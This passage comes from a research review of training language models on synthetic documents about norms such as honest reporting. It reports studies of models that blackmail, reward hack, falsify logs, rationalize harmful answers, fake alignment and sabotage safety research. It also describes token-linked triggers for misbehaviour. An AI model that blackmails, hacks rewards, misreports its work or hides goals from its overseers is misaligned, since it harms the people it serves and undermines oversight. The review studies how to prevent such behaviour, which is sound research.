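The auditing test can catch failures that single questions miss. For example, a single question won't show that a model gives up its opinion as soon as the user disagrees, because the user never replies.

Chat training improved all four results, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Training on documents improved most of them, and its gains often added to those from the chats. General ability stayed about the same. The team also tried replacing ordinary fine-tuning on the chats with preference training, using answers written without the trait as the rejected ones. This sometimes worked slightly better but was harder to keep stable, and the team does not recommend it.

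The documents took much more work than the chats. During the team's weeks of failed attempts, the model lost general abilities, which also made the safety tests hard to interpret. An agent that can no longer use its tools cannot leak a file, so it can look like an agent that refuses to. Chat training caused the same confusion when the synthetic chats contained no tool use, and a model that could not use a tool might invent an excuse. A developer testing the norm about honest failure would have to be especially careful here, since an invented excuse itself violates that norm. Mixing in chats from Gemini's ordinary training helped preserve the skills that were otherwise lost.

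One weakness of chats is that a model picks up their style along with their content. The team found that many of their synthetic answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and suspected that this encouraged the model to accept delusions. When they removed those answers and trained again, the share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test barely changed. The suspicion was apparently wrong, though the experiment showed that the model had been copying the pattern. Documents can describe a good answer without supplying an opening line to imitate. The team considers this an advantage, but one that may not outweigh the difficulty of getting documents to work.

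The Gemini results come from an informal research update. Unlike the cheese experiment, they don't show whether the documents changed what the model learned from the chats. The chats demonstrated the same traits that the documents described, so each kind of data could have improved behaviour on its own. To separate these explanations, the team would have needed to train models on the same chats after documents that explained the chats in different ways.

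## Whether seeding makes few or faulty labels go further

A developer who wants a model to report its failures honestly can collect more labels, collect better ones, or first train the model on documents describing that norm and hope to need fewer labels. This seeding is worthwhile only if it helps more than spending the same effort on the labels, which depends on whether the labels are just few or also wrong.

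### Fewer demonstrations of the same kind

Li and colleagues measured how many demonstrations their documents could replace. They kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens, varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, and ran the agentic misalignment evaluation on each model. On Qwen2.5-32B, models trained on the documents matched models trained without them using about 40 times fewer demonstrations. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did.

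A factor of 60 means that 1,250 demonstrations with seeding are as effective as 75,000 without it. The largest number of demonstrations tested is only 64 times the smallest, so this figure must come from comparing the two ends of the range, and each point on the curves comes from a single training run. The ratios also leave out the resources the documents require. Language models can write both documents and demonstrations, so a developer who can easily generate another 50,000 chats benefits less from needing fewer demonstrations than one whose demonstrations need expert review.

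The documents' advantage on Qwen3 largely disappeared when there were many demonstrations with reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that the test may have become too easy to show a difference, or that documents may add little once a model gets a lot of reasoning training. They say harder tests are needed to find out which.

### Situations that the demonstrations leave out

Seeding could be more valuable when labels cover too few kinds of situation, because documents can describe situations that nobody has demonstrated.

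Kutasov and colleagues hoped that demonstrating a few of Claude's traits would bring out the rest, and they cite a precedent from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers in that study trained a model on documents listing many biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during RL. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that this later training had left out. Although that behaviour was undesirable, seeding needs the same generalisation from demonstrated traits to ones that were only described.

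Baines and colleagues found a weaker effect in their shipping office. Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage. The documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations depended on only five. The other two were a weekly limit on each crew's voyages and a tie-break based on how often a crew had been deferred. For this test, every demonstration clearly put the charter ahead of profit.

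The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. In cases that depended on one of the two clauses not demonstrated, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, followed it 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them.

Some of this gain came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through a particular assignment. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. For Gemma 3 12B, they also removed the worked cases for all seven clauses, then trained the model on the ambiguous demonstrations, in which charter and profit agree. The model followed the charter in 37% of test cases, compared with 65% when the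 documents included worked cases and 22% with no charter documents. This suggests that a story in which an agent lists the ten missing recordings would teach the honest-reporting norm better than another essay about candour.

The same researchers ran a second test with "Python 4", an invented version of the Python programming language. Their documents described its rules, and the demonstrations used four of them. The researchers then gave the models problems designed to call for four other rules, such as writing AND and OR in capitals, and measured how often the models used them. Models not trained on the documents almost never used these rules. The table shows the results for models trained on the documents.

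| Model | Before demonstrations | After 256 training examples | After 1,024 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models had learned the rules from the documents, but training on partial demonstrations gradually made them lose the rules that weren't demonstrated. Baines and colleagues found this surprising. One possible explanation is that a model that sees hundreds of programs using the same four novelties learns that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes. If so, a rule's absence from the labels counts as evidence against it. In a further run, which used RL with reasoning, the model's use of the missing rules rose during training but levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

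The reward-model biases may have carried over better because a single aim, getting a high score, connects them, whereas a rule about crews' skills implies nothing about a weekly limit on voyages. If so, seeding should work better for norms that share a reason than for a list of separate requirements, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

### Better labels as a rival

When labels are ambiguous, a developer can also add a few clear ones. Baines and colleagues tested this in the shipping experiments by replacing 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations with cases where the clerk clearly put the charter before profit. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when the two motives conflicted. The models without charter documents had trained on ordinary text instead.

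| Model | Neither | Charter documents | 164 clear demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 37% | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 75% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 65% | 65% | 88% |

On average, the clear demonstrations did about as well as the documents. They contain at most about 200,000 tokens, while the document stage used between 50 million and 190 million. Demonstrations are therefore more efficient when a developer knows which two motives are being confused and can construct cases that separate them. Seeding makes more sense when nobody has noticed the ambiguity, or when the cases that would resolve it are too dangerous or too hard to stage.

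Anthropic's ethical-advice chats are another alternative to document training. Three million tokens of these chats reduced harmful actions as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, so the chats achieved the same reduction with 28 times less data and no document training. This ratio cannot be compared directly with Li and colleagues' ratios, because the Qwen models started with much higher rates of harmful actions.

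Claude wrote the chats by going through the constitution one section at a time and inventing users with difficult problems, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It drafted and revised each user's message, then answered it and rewrote the answer by referring to the relevant section. The final rewrite of the answer mattered, but revising the user's message made almost no difference. The chats therefore contain much of what a document about the constitution would, including the reasons, which may be why so few were enough.

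Kutasov and colleagues also made some of their RL training more varied. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added more complicated system prompts and definitions of tools that were not useful for the task. Models trained on this mixture improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. The researchers found that the gains from documents, better chats and more varied RL added to one another.

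### Measuring success with a weak supervisor

A student model trained on labels from a supervisor that is sometimes wrong may still outperform that supervisor. The performance gap recovered (PGR), defined earlier, measures how far it does so relative to a ceiling, the performance of the same model trained on correct labels.

Suppose a grader is right 70% of the time about whether an agent's report is honest. A strong model reaches 90% accuracy when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the grader's labels. The PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 0.5.

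Seeding makes the ceiling harder to determine, because documents about honest reporting could improve a model's judgement even when its labels are correct. Suppose that after seeding, the student reaches 84% and the ceiling rises to 94%. The PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.7 if measured against the old ceiling, but only to 14/24, or about 0.58, against the new one. More than half of the apparent gain is therefore a general improvement unrelated to overcoming bad labels.

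In December 2023, Burns and colleagues made this correction in the experiment that remains the closest precedent for seeding with weak labels. They trained a model on unlabelled chat answers before giving it a weak model's judgements. PGR on this task was usually only about 10%, but it reached 30–40% with the extra step and with training stopped at the best moment. The researchers used correct labels to find that moment, which a developer with only weak labels could not do.

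The timing matters because, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The student seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, simple training on weak labels would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of 0.

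More encouragingly, they found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, and that mistakes did less damage when they were harder to imitate. On language tasks, they added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. For the largest gap between student and supervisor, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student already tending towards the right predictions. That is a fair assumption for a quiz question, but less so for a norm the model has not yet adopted, and seeding might supply the right tendency.

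Later research has mostly gone in other directions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual approach as assuming that the strong model already represents the task well and looking for ways to improve the supervision. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) is more relevant to seeding because it concerns the student's starting point. In simulations with artificial data, the researchers varied the match, from 0 to 1, between the direction favoured by pretraining and the direction the task required. After brief training on weak labels, the student surpassed its supervisor only if the match exceeded a threshold. With long training, the student eventually fitted the supervisor's systematic errors and lost its advantage.

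If documents improve that match, they could move a model past the threshold. A small amount of seeding might then have no visible effect, while a larger amount had a big one. But the researchers set the starting point directly in a simple mathematical model and did not use documents to change it.

### Why wrong labels are harder to outweigh

A calculation shows how differently the two kinds of label treat a seeded norm. Suppose that one in ten of a grader's labels is wrong, and that two rules could explain them. One is "follow the norm", with a 10% chance that any label is a slip. The other is "copy the labeller, errors included", which predicts every label with certainty. For ten labels with one error,

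P(labels | follow the norm) = 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039

P(labels | copy the labeller) = 1

Ten labels with one error favour copying by about 26 to 1, so the model will still prefer the norm only if its prior odds for the norm were better than 26 to 1. For 100 labels with ten errors, the ratio is 26¹⁰, or roughly 10¹⁴ to 1. Documents that made the norm a thousand times more likely relative to copying would offset only about 20 of these labels.

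When labels are sparse but correct, as in the cheese example, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many there are, so even a modest influence from the documents persists.

This is an idealization. Most importantly, it ignores that a complicated pattern of errors should start with a very low prior. If the labeller makes errors at random, "copy the labeller" is a huge family of rules, one for every possible set of errors. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten errors among 100 labels. If the rules in the family share their prior equally, the norm needs prior odds of only about 8 to 1 against the whole family, instead of 10¹⁴ to 1. A list of past errors also wouldn't help predict the next case.

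Errors that follow a simple pattern don't incur this penalty. If the grader approves every report with a tidy table, one short rule describes all its errors, so most of the 10¹⁴ remains. The amount of error may therefore matter less than how easy the errors are to describe, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding about mistakes that are harder to imitate.

The calculation also assumes that the model learns a single rule, but a real model can follow the norm in most cases and copy the grader in one narrow set of cases. Training also often stops before a model has learned everything it can from its labels.

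*How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough notes from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar expectation without the arithmetic. It suggests that values already salient from pretraining may be easier to teach, because training only has to point to them. The values most at risk are those a model is often rewarded for violating during training, such as honesty on subjects where raters hold strong but mistaken opinions, and honesty about the quality of its own work. An agent violates the second kind of honesty when it invents a table of passing tests for a grader that cannot rerun them.

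### Seeding against contrary demonstrations

Developers' graders do make systematic errors of this kind. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer, the results were even worse than when they removed transcripts with harmful acts. They believe the model's scores tracked good conduct poorly in such situations. They do not claim that their methods, including seeding, would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

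Baines and colleagues came closest to testing seeding against faulty labels. Changing 2% of the shipping demonstrations to favour profit removed most of the charter documents' effect on GLM-4.5-Air. With ambiguous demonstrations, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 53 percentage points more often than the model trained on ordinary text. With the contrary ones, the lead was 8 points (13% of cases against 5%). For Gemma 3 12B the lead shrank from 43 points to 1, and Gemma 3 27B went from 32 points ahead to 5 behind. Using a billion tokens of midtraining instead of 190 million raised GLM-4.5-Air's 13% to only 17%.

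In another mixture, 10% of the demonstrations clearly favoured the charter, 10% clearly favoured profit, and the rest were ambiguous. This mixture removed most of the documents' effect. If the model could learn only one of these two motives, the clear cases would cancel out and the documents would determine which one the model learned. But a third rule, that the clerk sometimes follows the charter and sometimes pursues profit, explains the labels better than either motive does. Even balanced errors can therefore weaken a seeded norm if they make inconsistency look like the intended behaviour.

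Seeding held up better on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the original demonstrations with answers that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to violate Li and colleagues' spec. The table shows the rate of harmful actions for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Demonstrations replaced | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents lowered the rate of harm by 38 points when all the demonstrations were good and by 34 points when 2% were bad. They did not make the model less sensitive to the bad examples, which raised the rate by 25 points with the documents and 21 without. When 20% of the demonstrations were bad, the seeded model returned to 67%, its rate before either kind of training. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were bad.

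Li and colleagues had run a similar test and got flatter curves, which made seeding look more robust. But with no bad examples, their seeded Qwen2.5 model already took harmful actions in about half of the runs, compared with 5% in their main experiment, so it had little room to get worse. Baines and colleagues' steeper curve is more credible because their runs started close to the 5% rate, as did the released model when they retested it.

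The Qwen2.5 result also doesn't fit the simple calculation well. If training had only been choosing between two rules, the good demonstrations should have prevailed, because they outnumbered the bad ones 49 to 1. The model seems instead to have learned that the assistant usually follows the spec but sometimes does the opposite, and the blackmail scenario elicited the opposite behavior.

Documents might also be used to give the model another explanation for bad labels. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined midtraining with later fine-tuning on risky advice, and used an invented token to mark the unwanted behaviour. Under an ordinary system prompt, the models misbehaved much less than a comparison model without the intervention. When the researchers put the token in the prompt, misbehaviour rose to about the comparison model's level,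 even on subjects outside the risky advice. The models had learned the misbehaviour but tied it to the token. A developer could use this method to contain labels known to be faulty, as long as nobody puts the token in a prompt when the model is in use. It would be harder to apply to labels from a weak grader, whose mistakes nobody has identified.

### An experiment that is still missing

Baines and colleagues' contrary demonstrations are deliberate reversals by a capable model, but a weak supervisor makes mistakes on cases that are too hard for it and may be right on the rest. No published study seems to have trained seeded models on labels from a weaker supervisor and measured how much of the performance gap they recovered.

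The norm about honest failure would suit such a study. Each item would contain the log of an unfinished task and two reports on it, one with the missing work disclosed and one with it hidden. The label would mark the better report, so accuracy and PGR would be easy to calculate. Copies of one base model would first go through four kinds of preparation.

| Preparation | What it helps to establish |
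|---|---|
| Documents describing and explaining the norm | The effect of seeding |
| No documents | How the model learns from the labels alone |
| Documents of the same length and style on an unrelated subject | Whether any extra document training helps |
| Documents that approve of hiding gaps | Whether the stance matters or only the subject |

Every copy would then train on the same items with each of eight sets of labels. One set would be correct, and one would come from a real small model. The other six would have 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong. The errors would be either random flips or systematic, with the grader preferring the invented table whenever it could not rerun the tests. That makes 32 combinations, or 96 training runs with three seeds each.

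The runs on correct labels would provide a separate ceiling for each kind of preparation. Label error rates much below 10% would make PGR unreliable. With 5% of labels wrong and a ceiling of 97%, the gap between label accuracy and the ceiling is two points, so a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would shift the PGR by 0.5.

The test should score items inside the grader's blind spot separately from items outside it, because a single average could hide a model that is honest only when someone can check. The researchers should also record how often each model repeats the grader's mistakes, and measure accuracy throughout the first pass through the data, when each step adds new labels. If the calculation above is roughly right, the seeded models would keep their lead as labels accumulated if the errors were random, but lose it if they were systematic. Finally, the models should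 be tested on writing reports, since a model that has learned to pick the honest report may still not write one.

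## Whether the effect survives later training, and whether topic or stance drives it

After the first demonstrations, a model goes through preference training and RL, and much of the RL is on mathematics, code and tool use. Any of this later training could erase what the documents taught, as it largely did with Hu and colleagues' documents about a Claude that cheats. For seeding to be useful, a model that learned honest reporting from the accountants' newsletter must still report the dead test server after training on a long run of coding problems.

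It also matters whether the lasting effect comes from the documents' topic or their stance. In a story about an agent that invents its test results, the topic is honesty in AI systems and the stance is that the AI behaves badly. If the topic causes most of the effect, how the AIs in the documents behave matters less.

### Documents throughout pretraining

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

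The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. Each document described an AI in a similar scenario, the action it took and why it rejected the other. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

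The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, including on questions they did not cover. Removing existing text about AI also helped, but less. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data rarely showed an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the added documents often showed one considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

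The drop may mean less than its size suggests. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model may have had only a weak preference to begin with. The textbook questions also shared an author, a format and many themes with the others, which makes them a fairly easy test of generalization. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than behaving well as an agent, and these models were too small to be tested on that.

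The documents also worked when added late in training. In another version, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of them only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of base training, and in a third, they added the same amount in a final billion tokens after midtraining. Before post-training, adding the documents late changed the models' choices more than spreading ten times as much text throughout training. After post-training, the model with documents throughout did slightly better, with a misaligned rate of 13.2% compared with 15.2% for the model that had them only at the end. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining.

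### After chats and preference training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, which consisted of two passes through their chat data followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. They then tested the models with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. The gap between them was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, but the prompts differed between the two tests.

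The models trained with aligned documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. The cost of pretraining limited the researchers to one run per condition, so they could not tell how much of this difference was due to chance.

In most versions of the test, post-training slightly increased misaligned choices by the models that had started out best. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples in post-training, which were mostly about misuse, didn't match the test questions. If so, the post-training was not a strong test of whether the effect lasts. It neither reinforced what the documents taught nor rewarded the model for abandoning it, and it included no RL.

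Before post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs was the worst of the four. Afterwards, it unexpectedly chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt, though still more often than the model trained on aligned documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on descriptions of bad conduct early may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. But when they added the documents about misaligned AIs only late in base training, the increase in misalignment could last through post-training.

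### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested these documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on documents about aligned AIs and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, roughly 340 million tokens each. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had supervised training and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering. None had safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The three models ended up about equally capable.

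On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on aligned documents scored best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

OpenAI then ran seven chat tests, including one that measured compliance with its Model Spec and one that replayed real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception. On five of them, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions affecting people's wellbeing. Both models scored at least as well as the model trained without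 these documents on all seven tests, and substantially better on the blackmail and wellbeing tests.

Even this pattern disappeared in the agent tests, which measured covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. For example, the model trained on aligned documents was the best at not falsifying logs but the worst at a task that involved checking long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

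OpenAI describes these as early negative results, and says that other kinds of alignment midtraining might generalize better and that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The token count seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues got large effects from 500 million tokens added late in training, although their model and tests were different.

### Separating topic from stance

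The salience hypothesis is one possible explanation for OpenAI's chat results. Suppose one newsletter describes an agent that left two ledger totals blank, and another describes an agent that made them up, which lost the controller a week of work. Under this hypothesis, training on either newsletter makes a model more likely to detect when a report might contain a hidden gap, even though the two agents behave in opposite ways. If the model has already learned that people disapprove of made-up figures, this may be enough to improve its behaviour.

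With two opposed sets of documents and a model that trained on neither, a rough calculation can separate the effects. If m is the rate of misaligned choices,

stance effect = m(misaligned documents) − m(aligned documents)

topic effect = ½ [m(misaligned documents) + m(aligned documents)] − m(no documents)

Before post-training, the stance effect on Tice and colleagues' article questions is 51 − 9 = 42 points. The topic effect is 30 − 45 = −15 points, so on average the two kinds of document lowered the rate of misaligned choices. On the textbook questions, the stance effect is 34 points and the topic effect is −17.

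The negative topic effects are weaker evidence than they seem. The calculation assumes that aligned and misaligned documents would push the model equally far in opposite directions if the topic had no effect. But web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so adding more may change the model little, while stories about well-behaved AI are rarer, so adding them could change it a lot. The average would then fall even if the topic had no effect.

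The evidence is stronger where documents about misaligned AIs led to better behaviour than no documents at all. Tice and colleagues found this after post-training for the model with documents throughout, and OpenAI found it on some chat tests. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment failures more salient, which helped the model learn good behaviour from RL more efficiently. This explanation is incomplete, because the RL rewarded success at reasoning tasks and included no safety training. Still, scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during RL, so the model seems to have learned some relevant behaviour from it.

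Some of the benefit could have come from training on 340 million more tokens of prose, whatever its subject, because OpenAI's third model had no extra document training. A comparison with documents on an unrelated subject, such as urban planning, would have tested this. OpenAI also points out that the documents may have taught the models to recognize alignment tests, in which case their scores would improve more than their behavior in real use.

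The stance of a document can also be hard to define. One of the documents about misaligned AIs is a news feature on an AI monitor that notices a security flaw and says nothing. The article presents the silence as a finding from safety research and discusses how future systems should be designed. A model could learn from it that AI monitors keep quiet, or that people regard this as a failure. Documents that approved of the silence would test the effect of stance more clearly, but might do more harm.

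Hu and colleagues' two opposed sets of documents were closer to this. They were about Claude by name and moved reward hacking in opposite directions, so stance clearly mattered. OpenAI's documents described various fictional AIs, which a model is less likely to treat as descriptions of itself. This contrast and the question results suggest that stance matters most when the test resembles the documents or the documents are plainly about the model, and that topic accounts for more of the effect that remains in unfamiliar situations. The evidence for the claim about topic is thin, since it rests mainly on one run of each of OpenAI's three models.

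### RL that rewards harmless behaviour

Anthropic's results on persistence are more positive. To find out whether the gains from documents about Claude's constitution would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model:

- The baseline had only general supervised training on chats and agent tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses.
- A second version trained on documents about the constitution, then on the same general data.
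- Another trained on the documents, then on high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour.
- The last trained on the documents, then on high-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs.

All four then went through RL in environments that reward harmlessness. The researchers tested them repeatedly during RL, using the agentic misalignment evaluation, questions about the constitution and a broader automated alignment assessment. They report that the gains from the documents and the better demonstrations persisted, and that both combined well with RL to give a better final model. The baseline also improved during RL, which they take as evidence that RL did not cause Claude 4's blackmail.

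Only the comparison between the baseline and the version with the same general data isolates the documents' effect. The experiment is also a weaker test of whether that effect lasts than OpenAI's was, because the RL rewarded conduct that the constitution recommends, so a model that already behaved well would get high rewards for continuing to do so. It shows that harmlessness training does not erase the documents' effect or make them redundant, but it doesn't show whether the effect would survive months of RL on coding problems. It also can't separate the effect of topic from that of stance, since no version was trained on documents that opposed the constitution.

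### Constitution documents in a 120-billion-parameter model

Desiree Cho and colleagues tried a similar intervention on Nemotron Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. According to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, they trained it on documents based on Anthropic's constitution and tested it at three stages. The models trained on these documents blackmailed less than a control and did better on safety questions, including unfamiliar ones. Their advantage was less persistent in situations that involved pressure or conflicting values.

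*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) later retested one of the released versions, whose midtraining data was half constitution documents and half ordinary text. The control had only ordinary text. The table combines Cho and colleagues' blackmail rates from before chat training with the retest's results for the later stages.

| Stage | With constitution documents | Control | Difference |
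|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points |
| After the final stage | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points |

The model with the documents did not keep its good behaviour. It went from never blackmailing anyone to doing so in almost a third of runs, though it still blackmailed less often than the control. Nutter and colleagues ran the scenario 400 times per model. If the runs are independent, a difference of 5.5 points could easily be chance, but one of 12.5 points is unlikely to be.

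Blackmail increased in both models after supervised fine-tuning, so forgetting the documents can't fully explain the change. The fine-tuning may have taught both models to act more effectively as agents, including in harmful ways. Some of the increase could also come from differences in how the two groups ran the test.

It is unclear whether these figures apply to RL. Nutter and colleagues describe the final stage as RL, but the University of Oxford describes the last of the three stages as benign fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. If they mean the same stage, the 32.5% was measured after more training on harmless material, which is a gentler test than RL.

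On three other alignment tests, the model trained on the documents averaged 94 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning, and the control averaged 93. Nutter and colleagues avoided most of the erosion by adding the weight changes from document training to the model after post-training, a method known as grafting. However, a grafted model learned from its demonstrations without first being trained on the documents.

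### RL that ignores or opposes the norm

RL can weaken a seeded motive without rewarding the opposite one. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, on the shipping clerk's ambiguous cases, where charter and profit agree. After supervised training on these cases, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 34 points more often than a control when charter and profit conflicted. After RL on the same kind of task, with no written reasoning, the lead was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

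When the models could reason before answering, the charter documents gave a moderate initial advantage that shrank slightly over 256 steps of RL. The models often used the charter to narrow down their options, sometimes quoting phrases they could only have learned from the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This may be because RL strengthens whatever method a model already uses to earn reward, and comparing prices is easier than checking seven clauses.

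Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tried RL that directly rewards breaking the rules. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, a short constitution using synthetic documents, demonstrations, and RL with a judge that rewarded following the constitution. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60% by then, and by 120 steps they were about level with the original. Continuing to reward the constitution on some of the other prompts held the rate to 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against causing harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

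The constitution also changed how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In the example that gave Khursheed and colleagues their title, the argument was that a shiv was too small a weapon to count.

In a second experiment, they trained models in coding environments that could be hacked for reward. The original model's hack rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and models trained on the constitution learned to hack as well. But the constitution-trained models continued to hack less than the original on simple writing tasks, so the effect of their earlier training seems to have lasted best on tasks that looked nothing like the RL environments.

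These experiments combined documents with two other kinds of training and started from a finished chat model, so they can't show how much the documents contributed. But if all three together didn't stop the model from learning what RL rewarded, documents alone probably wouldn't have either.

### Why the results disagree

The four studies of persistence differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

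| Study | Documents | Model | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs in scenarios like the test questions | 6.9 billion parameters | Chats and preference pairs, some about safety | Large gain on similar questions |
| OpenAI | The same | Similar to o4-mini | Reasoning, with no safety training | Small gain on similar questions, none that was consistent elsewhere |
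| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Haiku-class | Chats, then RL for harmlessness | Gains persisted in several tests |
| Cho and colleagues, retested | Claude's constitution | 120 billion parameters | Chats, then a disputed final stage | Smaller gain on blackmail, little on the other tests averaged |

Model size alone does not explain the pattern, because the 120-billion-parameter model kept part of its advantage on blackmail. But a more capable model may behave better on easy questions without training on any documents, which leaves less room for improvement. All of OpenAI's models scored high on the questions where Tice and colleagues had found their largest effect.

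The content of the later training probably matters more. Harmlessness RL supported what Anthropic's documents taught, and the gains lasted. Reasoning training neither supported nor opposed what OpenAI's documents taught, and most of the effect faded. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the opposite of what they had taught, and the model learned the rewarded behavior. The most direct test would be to compare these kinds of RL on the same document-trained model, but no study has done this.

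The choice of test also accounts for some of the disagreement. Documents affected blackmail in all three studies that measured it. In OpenAI's experiment, blackmail was one of the few tests on which models trained on aligned documents did better than those trained on misaligned ones, and the only chat test on which RL did not improve the models. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' view that a model relies on what it learned from documents in situations its later training does not cover. If that is right, seeding would have its most lasting effect in situations developers forget to include in post-training, and would add less where labels are plentiful.

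The type of document may matter too. Tice and colleagues tried fiction, including 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion. The fiction did much worse than their documents about specific scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues' far smaller set of stories reduced harmful actions. Tice and colleagues suggest that their fiction did worse because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a small model can't generalize from a friendly companion to a high-stakes decision. Either explanation could be right, since Kutasov and colleagues used a more capable model and their stories were about AIs acting on the principles of a constitution.

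An effect that disappears from the final scores could still have been useful during training. Tice and colleagues raise the possibility that a model acquires a bad goal early in post-training, realizes that it is being trained, and pretends to be aligned so that the goal survives. A model that started post-training close to the intended values would be less likely to acquire such a goal. Two models could therefore look equally well behaved at the end even though one was hiding a bad goal. Tice and colleagues did not test this, and their multiple-choice questions could not detect the difference.

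## When documents contradict an association the model already has

RL environments often contain flaws their developers haven't found, so a model can earn reward for cheating regardless of what its earlier documents taught. Seeding might still limit the harm if it changed what else the model learned from the cheating. Jose and Stastny tested this in September 2026, and their documents made the outcome worse.

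### How cheating spreads, and how a prompt contains it

Learning to reward hack, like training on insecure code, can cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task to unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny built on a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to exploit flawed coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research.

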